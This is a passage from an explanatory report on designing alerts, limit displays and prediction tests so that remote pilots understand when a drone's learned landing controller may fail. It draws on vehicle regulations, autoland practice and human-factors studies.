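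The UN has since adopted broader rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185. It adopted them on 24 June, and they start in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers have to show through a safety case that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

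In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the handover rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. Under one proposal, an advance notice to get ready would not count as the start of the handover. Under others, the car would go straight to its fallback if there was too little time for a handover, and would promptly tell the user if it cancelled a handover, and why. Manufacturers do not have to follow these proposals yet.

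Under EASA's objective EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. EASA leaves the timing of explanations to the applicant (EXP-15). The explanations should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11), help the user judge whether the system's action is appropriate (EXP-12), and contain less detail when time is short (EXP-13). Users should be able to ask for more (EXP-16), and the applicant must ensure that explanations are valid (EXP-17).

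EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision during a time-critical situation, and allows the explanation to come afterwards. Matsuo and colleagues arranged their messages in the same way. EASA also wants a system to announce an action in advance if it affects the operation, partly to avoid startling the user. A drone that has to stop suddenly above a roof can't give this warning, so the pilot needs to know from the briefing card that sudden stops may happen.

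### One status or several levels

Designers disagree about whether to show only two states, inside and outside the limits, or to add levels between them. Having only two states makes it clear who is responsible. An intermediate level such as "reduced performance" is less clear, because the pilot may assume that the drone will cope while the designers assume that the pilot is now watching closely. More levels also mean more messages, especially when conditions fluctuate around a boundary.

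However, a single status changes only at the boundary, which may be too late. It also gives the same alarm for a slightly odd picture as for a 12 m/s gust. A learned controller's performance usually declines gradually, so a display that jumps from "inside" to "outside" misrepresents it.

Airliners have long used capability levels for automatic landing. In the Airbus A320 family, the top of each pilot's main flight display shows the current level, such as CAT 3 DUAL, CAT 3 SINGLE or CAT 2. With CAT 3 DUAL, the aircraft can still complete an automatic landing after a single failure. With CAT 3 SINGLE, a failure may end the automatic landing, and the pilots must then take over or go around. If a fault lowers the level, the pilots hear three clicks and check whether the new level still permits an approach in the current visibility.

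Below 200 feet, the displayed capability level normally freezes, and a red AUTOLAND light warns of the few problems that need immediate action, such as a large deviation from the landing path. Pilots therefore get a simple alarm when they don't have time to use the detailed levels. The levels reflect only the condition of the equipment, so an A320 can show CAT 3 DUAL in a crosswind above the automatic-landing limit, and the pilots have to check the wind themselves.

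General Motors' driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, has a light bar on the steering wheel. Steady green means the system is steering, flashing green means the driver should look at the road, and flashing red means the driver should take over. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop and switches on its hazard lights.

In both systems, a change of level can change what the person has to do. The same should be true of the drone's levels. "Confidence 0.7" and "confidence 0.6" should not be separate levels if the pilot would do the same thing in both cases. The message experiments did not compare a single status with graded levels, so this conclusion rests on practice and argument.

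A sensible compromise for the drone is to keep responsibility plain and grade only the alerts. The screen always shows either "Automatic" or "You are flying". Above that line, an alert can have one of three headings:

- PLAN: the drone is carrying on, and the pilot should make a decision in the next few minutes.
- CHOOSE: the drone is hovering or climbing by itself, and the pilot has to decide what it does next.
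- FLY: the drone cannot hold its position, and the pilot must take control now.

The October proposal on advance notices makes a similar distinction, since a warning to get ready would leave the car in charge.

### False alarms and busy pilots

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the pilot has to do in response. In the earlier example of 10,000 landings, the detector gave 590 alerts, of which only 16% were correct. If pilots had to land by hand for two minutes after every alert, they would spend almost 20 hours doing so. If they instead checked the video for 20 seconds while the drone hovered, they would spend about 3.3 hours. A developer who cannot improve the detector can therefore still reduce the harm by choosing a less demanding response.

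Pilots who see many false alarms may start to dismiss them without looking. A button marked "OK" makes this easy. A better prompt would require pilots to look at the picture, for example by having them tap the centre of the pad.

Alerts also tend to arrive when pilots are busiest, because the gust that pushes one drone past its limit makes it harder to land another by hand. Regulation 157 requires cars to suspend entertainment on built-in displays as soon as a takeover request begins, and it lets the system's warnings take priority over others. The drone's software could likewise hold back routine PLAN messages while the pilot is flying by hand, but it should still show FLY alerts.

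When a pilot has five drones landing at once, several alerts can arrive together because drones in the same neighbourhood share the same weather. At 590 alerts per 10,000 landings, the chance of two or more alerts together would be only about 3% if alerts were independent, but one storm cloud could stop all five drones within seconds. If each landing by hand takes two minutes, the last drone has to wait eight minutes. It needs enough battery for that wait as well as the landing, or it has to fly home by itself. The pilot should also get one grouped alert, such as "Too dark: all five drones have stopped", instead of five separate alarms.

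A British paper among the October documents on road vehicles distinguishes several kinds of remote support, including remote driving, in which a person performs the driving task, and remote assistance, in which the person supplies information while the automation keeps driving. Assistance suits a pilot with several drones better, because the pilot can answer a question about a pad in seconds and move on. The paper also raises the possibility of requirements for what a vehicle does when the expected support doesn't come. A drone pilot may also fail to answer, so every PLAN or CHOOSE message should state what the drone will do in that case.

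### "Outside limits" or "failed"

The drone has to stop whether the wind is too strong or a sensor has broken, so the cause hardly matters in the first few seconds, but it does affect what the pilot does next. If conditions are outside the limits but nothing is broken, the drone may be able to land automatically when the wind drops, though other drones nearby may soon have the same problem. After a failure, waiting usually doesn't help, and the other drones are probably fine.

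The wording also affects what pilots learn. A pilot who reads "automatic landing failed" every windy evening may come to distrust the controller in calm weather too. If the wind sensor has broken but the message is "outside limits", the pilot may wait in vain for conditions to improve. Regulation 157 separates the two messages by requiring an indication of failures as well as a signal for takeover requests.

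Sometimes the software cannot determine the cause of a problem. A dark picture, for example, may come from a cloud or a faulty camera. The message should then report only what the monitor detected, such as "picture too dark". A missing wind reading needs a separate message, such as "cannot check the wind".

The wording should also make clear whether the pilot can use the function again. Under Regulation 157, after a fallback stop, whatever its cause, a driver can reactivate the system only once the engine has restarted. The drone could instead make automatic landing available again once conditions have stayed within the limits for two minutes, with the pilot responsible for restarting it. Campbell, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving*, caution that frequent switching between automated and manual control can sometimes reduce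 performance. The two-minute wait would limit such switching.

### The drone's messages

Following the experiments, each message should begin with the drone's name and the action, then give the cause in a few words. A longer explanation can wait until the drone is safe. With invented figures, the three messages might look like this:

| Situation | What the drone does | Message | Explanation afterwards |
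|---|---|---|---|
| Wind rising towards the 8 m/s limit for a 1.2 kg parcel, with touchdown due ten seconds before the limit | Keeps flying, but will not start the descent without an answer | PLAN. Drone B: choose another pad or send it home. Wind reaches the limit in 4 minutes. No answer in 1 minute: B flies home. | Parcels over 1 kg lower the wind limit from 10 to 8 m/s. |
| A storm cloud suddenly darkens the picture four metres above the pad | Stops, climbs to 20 metres and hovers without using the camera | CHOOSE. Drone A: wait or send it home. Too dark for automatic landing. No answer in 2 minutes: A flies home. | The picture was darker than the controller's limit. Storm clouds can cause this even at midday. |
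| A glass roof reflects the drone's lights | Stops and hovers | CHOOSE. Drone C: open the video and tap the pad. If you can't find it, send C home. Picture unlike the training pictures. No answer in 2 minutes: C flies home. | Reflections on glass may have caused this. Nobody has tested automatic landing on this kind of roof. |

The wind message needs only a soft tone, because the pilot has a minute to read it. The other two messages should come with a short spoken alert, such as "Drone A, too dark", since the pilot may be watching another video feed. Matsuo and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted faster to sounds and vibrations than to visual requests.

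The message about the storm cloud doesn't offer landing by hand. A takeover request is useful when the person can do what the automation can't, but this pilot would see the same dark picture. Landing by hand should be an option only if the pilot has another view of the pad, such as from a roof camera.

With the glass roof, the pilot can provide information the monitor lacks. The software compares the point the pilot taps with the point the controller is aiming for. If they are far apart, automatic landing stays off. If they match, the pilot may let the drone continue, but should watch the whole descent because the reflections will change as the drone gets closer to the glass.

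## Testing whether operators predict behaviour better near the limits

To test whether its briefing card, margin display and messages have helped pilots understand the controller better, a company can describe an upcoming landing, ask pilots what the drone will do, and then show them the outcome. The most informative cases are just inside and just outside the limits, because almost anyone can predict a landing in calm air or in a storm.

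### Why ratings and reaction times are not enough

Researchers often ask people how well they understand a system instead of testing them. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for instance, participants rated the statement "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves". That feeling may be mistaken. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving study with 24 participants, acknowledges that its questions about mutual understanding did not assess whether drivers' mental models matched the automation.

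Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared people's self-ratings with their actual performance. They trained controllers to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw explanations of a controller's behaviour and picked its goal from the list, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With a video of a similar moment from training, people were right 53% of the time. With the other three types of explanation, they were right 35%, 29% and 23% of the time. People's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the explanations did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation described the next move, more confident answers were less often right.

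Reaction times have a different weakness, because a pilot can react quickly without predicting what the controller will do. A pilot who responds quickly to a takeover request may only be obeying the sound, and one who takes over at every gust will also look fast. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe response time as easy to measure but very noisy. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, participants took about as long to give right answers as wrong ones for three of the four explanations.

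Asking people whether they would use a system is better, but their answers mix their prediction with how much a failure would matter to them. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), users consider whether they want a robot arm to pour corn into a pan, given the robot's own estimate of eight successes in ten tries and its record of three successes in five tries at a similar task. Two people could both expect 70% success and still decide differently because one of them minds a spill more.

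A prediction can be scored as right or wrong. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. Explanations from the paper's method made them significantly more accurate, and they did not differ significantly in accuracy from people who read expert-written explanations. But Gyevnar and Towers point out that a single action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds. They also suggest asking what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For the drone, the question could be "How strong would the wind have to be before this landing failed?", which directly tests where the pilot thinks the boundary is.

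### What people work out without help

Farah, Bhusari and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis to Assess the Operational Design Domain*, tested drivers' grasp of a real ODD on public roads in the Netherlands. Nineteen people each drove a Tesla Model S for 55 km with its lane-keeping system, Autosteer. A safety driver explained the system beforehand. Just after each of four situations, the drivers rated their trust and said whether the situation was inside the ODD, outside it or possibly either. Farah and colleagues had classified the situations from Tesla's manual:

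| Situation | Classification | Drivers who disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild to moderate curve | Inside | 6% |
| Well-lit tunnel | Inside | 13% |
| City road with no markings at its edge | Outside | 69% |
| Near an off-ramp | Unclear, because Autosteer may or may not work | 81% |

None of the drivers classified all four correctly. Most thought both the city road and the off-ramp were inside the ODD. Their trust averaged 4 out of 5 and did not correlate significantly with their awareness of the ODD. Experience with a Tesla made no significant difference either. Farah and colleagues suggest that drivers may have misjudged the city road because they could switch Autosteer on there.

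The drivers answered after seeing how the car behaved, so this was not a true prediction test. A driver whose car had just passed the off-ramp without trouble had some reason to call it "inside". The question was also about the manual's classification, not what the car would do. A drone pilot needs to know both, because the controller may land well in some conditions that the card prohibits. The test was also small, and the percentages fit 16 answers per situation, not 19.

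Some boundaries are much easier to learn from experience than others. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers checked objects on a simulated production line with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents each time they accepted correct advice and lost 16 cents each time they accepted wrong advice. They could instead have the answer computed, which earned nothing. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

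In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. One worker learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and realised only after about 45 rounds that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned less when Marvin's mistakes followed two patterns instead of one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more features.

Randomness made an even bigger difference. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects in a pattern and right about all the others, workers still improved with practice. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the others, the share of workers who chose the best action stayed close to 50%.

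The drone's boundary is probably of this last kind, because near its limits the drone sometimes fails inside them and often succeeds outside them. A pilot is therefore unlikely to learn where the limits are by watching landings, especially as most landings are far from them. The evidence has weaknesses, though. Each condition had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, so typical workers probably learned less than the results suggest. The study also measured whether workers accepted the advice, not whether they expected it to be right. With those payments, a worker should accept advice only if it is more than 80% likely to be right, so a worker who rejected it may still have expected it to be right.

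Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Participants studied a ranked feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted without feedback which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. The researchers theorised that people can predict an algorithm if it follows a concept that comes readily to mind, forms a single idea, and has the same meaning for the person as it does in the algorithm. Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others; guessing would give 50%. Some of the predictable algorithms used large AI models, so complexity alone did not prevent prediction.

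The theory is another reason to state the drone's limits in terms that pilots can observe. However, rankings are very different from drone landings, and the algorithms that met all three conditions did not have a blurred boundary like the drone's.

People may also behave differently when a case is unlike the training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) recruited 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks and gave each worker ten familiar and ten out-of-distribution cases. In two tasks, the workers predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release or reoffend. The simple models were trained only on older defendants, so the out-of-distribution cases were people under 25 or 26. In the third task, the workers guessed professions from biographies, and the out-of-distribution biographies were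 shorter than those in training.

Workers agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on defendants unlike those in its training data, but not on unfamiliar biographies. At least some of this drop came from how people judge young defendants, rather than from recognising the model's limits, because in the release task it also appeared among workers who had never seen the model's predictions. Interactive explanations made workers in the two defendant tasks more likely to find the assistance useful, but did not improve their decisions. To test whether people recognise a model's limits, researchers have to ask them to predict what the model will do.

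### Separating knowledge from caution

Suppose pilots with only the briefing card correctly predict 60% of the failed landings near the limits and wrongly predict failure for 20% of the successful ones. With a margin display, the figures are 80% and 30%. The pilots foresee more failures with the display, but partly because they predict failure more often.

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that each landing gives the pilot an impression of danger, and that the pilot predicts failure when this impression exceeds a personal cut-off. The impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for successful landings and one for failures. With H as the share of failures correctly predicted and F as the share of successes wrongly predicted to fail, the formulas are

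d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, so it measures how well the pilot tells failures from successes. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. The pilot is reluctant to predict failure when c is positive and predicts it readily when c is negative.

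| | Failures predicted | False predictions of failure | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card only | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Card and display | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

The display made pilots better at telling failures from successes, but it also made them more willing to predict failure. If the card-only pilots had been willing enough to predict failure that they too made 30% false predictions, they would have predicted 72% of failures without understanding the controller any better. By this estimate, about 12 of the 20 percentage points gained came from pilots being more willing to predict failure, and the other 8 from their being better at telling when it would happen.

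The Dutch road test is a rough example of the opposite bias. About 31% of drivers correctly placed the city road outside the ODD, and at most 9% of answers wrongly placed the curve or tunnel outside it. These figures give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.9. The drivers seem to have partly recognised the difference but strongly tended to answer "inside".

Researchers should calculate d′ for each pilot and then average the results. If one pilot has rates of 90% and 50% and another has 50% and 10%, each has a d′ of 1.28. Averaging their percentages first gives 70% and 30%, and a d′ of only 1.05. If a pilot predicts every failure, d′ has no finite value, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers commonly fix this by adding 0.5 to each count of predicted failures and 1 to each total number of landings, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

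### A test for the drone's pilots

The company could randomly assign its pilots to four groups with equal training time. The first group learns only the drone's overall success rate. This is a weak guide because, as Cancro and colleagues point out, someone who knows that a system is right 99% of the time still can't tell whether a particular case is the exception. The second group also gets the briefing card. The third gets the card and a plain display of wind, weight and time of day, and the fourth gets the card and the margin display. Comparing the last two groups would show whether calculating the margin helps, or whether pilots only needed the readings in one place.

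The test cases need to cover more than the distance from a limit:

| Type of case | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Far inside the limits | 3 m/s, 0.5 kg, midday | Whether the pilot expects failure everywhere |
| Just inside | 7.5 m/s, 1.5 kg, midday | Whether the pilot knows how the controller performs close to the 8 m/s limit |
| Just outside | 8.5 m/s, 1.5 kg, midday | Whether the pilot assumes that crossing the limit always means failure |
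| Far outside | 14 m/s, 1.5 kg, midday | Whether the pilot recognises a hopeless landing |
| Untrained combination | 5.5 m/s, 1.9 kg, 40 minutes before sunset | Whether the pilot treats permitted conditions as practised ones |
| Condition the drone doesn't measure | 3 m/s, 0.5 kg, glass roof | Whether the pilot still looks at the video |

The developers run every case many times in the simulator, with the drone's automatic stop switched off, and repeat some at a test site. They should include failures inside the limits and successes outside them, because otherwise a pilot who had memorised the card would get a perfect score. For each case, the pilot sees the video and any display up to the start of the descent, then predicts whether the controller will land properly if it carries on and, if not, whether the drone will stop by itself. The second prediction matters because a pilot who expects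 the drone to stop for standing water may not intervene.

Near a limit, the same conditions can produce a good landing one time and a bad one the next, so even a perfectly informed pilot will sometimes predict wrongly. The company can therefore also ask pilots how many of ten such landings would fail, convert the answer to a probability, and average the squared difference between that probability and each outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). If 30% of these landings fail, a pilot who answers "three" has an average squared error of 0.21, while one who answers "none" has 0.30.

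For pilots with a display, one case in five should include a fault, such as a frozen wind reading or a warning that arrives 20 seconds late. The pilots know that faults can occur, but not when. The company scores these cases separately and compares the results with the card-only group's results on the same cases, because pilots with an inaccurate display did worse than pilots with none in the icing-aid experiment.

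Participants get no feedback during the test and retake it later with new cases. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used this design with 39 lay people, who learned how two simulated robots choose their routes and then predicted routes in unfamiliar layouts. Thirty of them returned for the second test 24 to 36 hours later. The three teaching methods produced no significant difference in either test, but only 8 to 12 people per method took the second one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The drone's pilots may not meet some limits until months after their training, so their retest should come after about six months rather than a day.

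The participants should be trained remote pilots, because lay people may not know how a gust affects a drone, while experienced pilots may wrongly expect the controller to perform poorly wherever they would. After the quiet test, the same pilots should supervise five simulated drones. In some runs, the software can occasionally freeze the scene so that the pilot can make a prediction. In others, it records whether the pilot intervenes. Recording interventions is necessary because many of the trained drivers on Volvo's test track knew a limit and still failed to act on it.

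If each pilot judges 20 failures and 20 successes near the limits, chance alone gives an individual's d′ a standard error of about 0.43. The company would then need about 40 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in d′ from 1.09 to 1.37, and more if pilots differ in skill. Doubling the number of cases per pilot would roughly halve the number of pilots needed.

### How such a test can mislead

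- Easy cases can hide poor performance near the limits. A pilot who gets every easy case right and guesses on the rest scores 90% if four in five cases are easy.
- Pilots can be right for the wrong reason. In the ranking experiment, 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of rankings correctly although their description of the algorithm matched it poorly or not at all. Popowski and colleagues explain that many posts with a lot of likes also have a lot of views. A pilot who thinks that cold makes the drone fail would likewise do well on windy winter evenings, so the test needs some cold, calm cases and some warm, windy ones.
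- The display may give the answer away. If it reads "landing will fail", the test measures reading. The company should therefore also test pilots with the display switched off, to find out what they have learned from it.
- Failures are far more common in the test than in service, so pilots may come to expect them. Their criterion in the test may then differ from their criterion at work. A long session with rare failures would give a better estimate.
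- If the simulator is unrealistic, an experienced pilot who predicts the real drone correctly will lose points.
- Excluding the lowest scorers, as Bansal and colleagues did to remove careless online workers, would make a display look better than it is. The pilots who understand it least still have to use it.

### What result would justify using the display

A higher d′ is necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depends on what pilots do with their predictions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 landings near the limits would fail. With the display in the example, pilots correctly predict 80 of these failures instead of 60, but they also wrongly predict failure 270 times instead of 180. If they send the drone home whenever they predict a failure, the display prevents 20 more bad landings but delays 90 more parcels that would have arrived safely.

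If the pilots land by hand instead, the benefit depends on how well they do it. If 5% of their manual landings in these conditions fail, the display prevents 19 failures and causes 4.5 new ones. If 20% fail, it prevents 16 and causes 18, so the company would be better off without it. The two effects are equal when about 18% of manual landings fail.

The company should set its requirements before anyone takes the test. Reasonable ones for this display would be:

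1. Near the limits, pilots with the margin display have a higher average d′ than those with the card alone and those with the plain readings. The 95% confidence interval for each difference excludes zero. With 40 equally skilled pilots per group, a measured gain of 0.27 would have an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.46.
2. The expected number of bad landings falls once the company has counted those that result from unnecessary interventions.
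3. On untrained combinations, unmeasured conditions and faulty displays, pilots with the display do no worse than card-only pilots, within a margin fixed in advance.
4. The first and third results hold at the six-month retest.
5. Pilots supervising five drones also intervene in more of the landings that would fail, without a matching rise in needless interventions.

If c falls but d′ stays the same, the display has only made pilots more cautious, much as the video about limitations did for drivers. The company could probably get the same effect more cheaply by lowering the wind limits on the card. If d′ rises but pilots do badly when the display is faulty, the company should improve the monitor or make faults more obvious, then test again.

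A pass applies only to the software version that the pilots saw. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a more accurate update can make people and an AI perform worse together if the update introduces mistakes where people have learned to trust the AI. After retraining the controller, the developers should rerun all the test cases in the simulator and look for landings that used to succeed but now fail. If they find any near the limits, the pilots need a new card and a new test.
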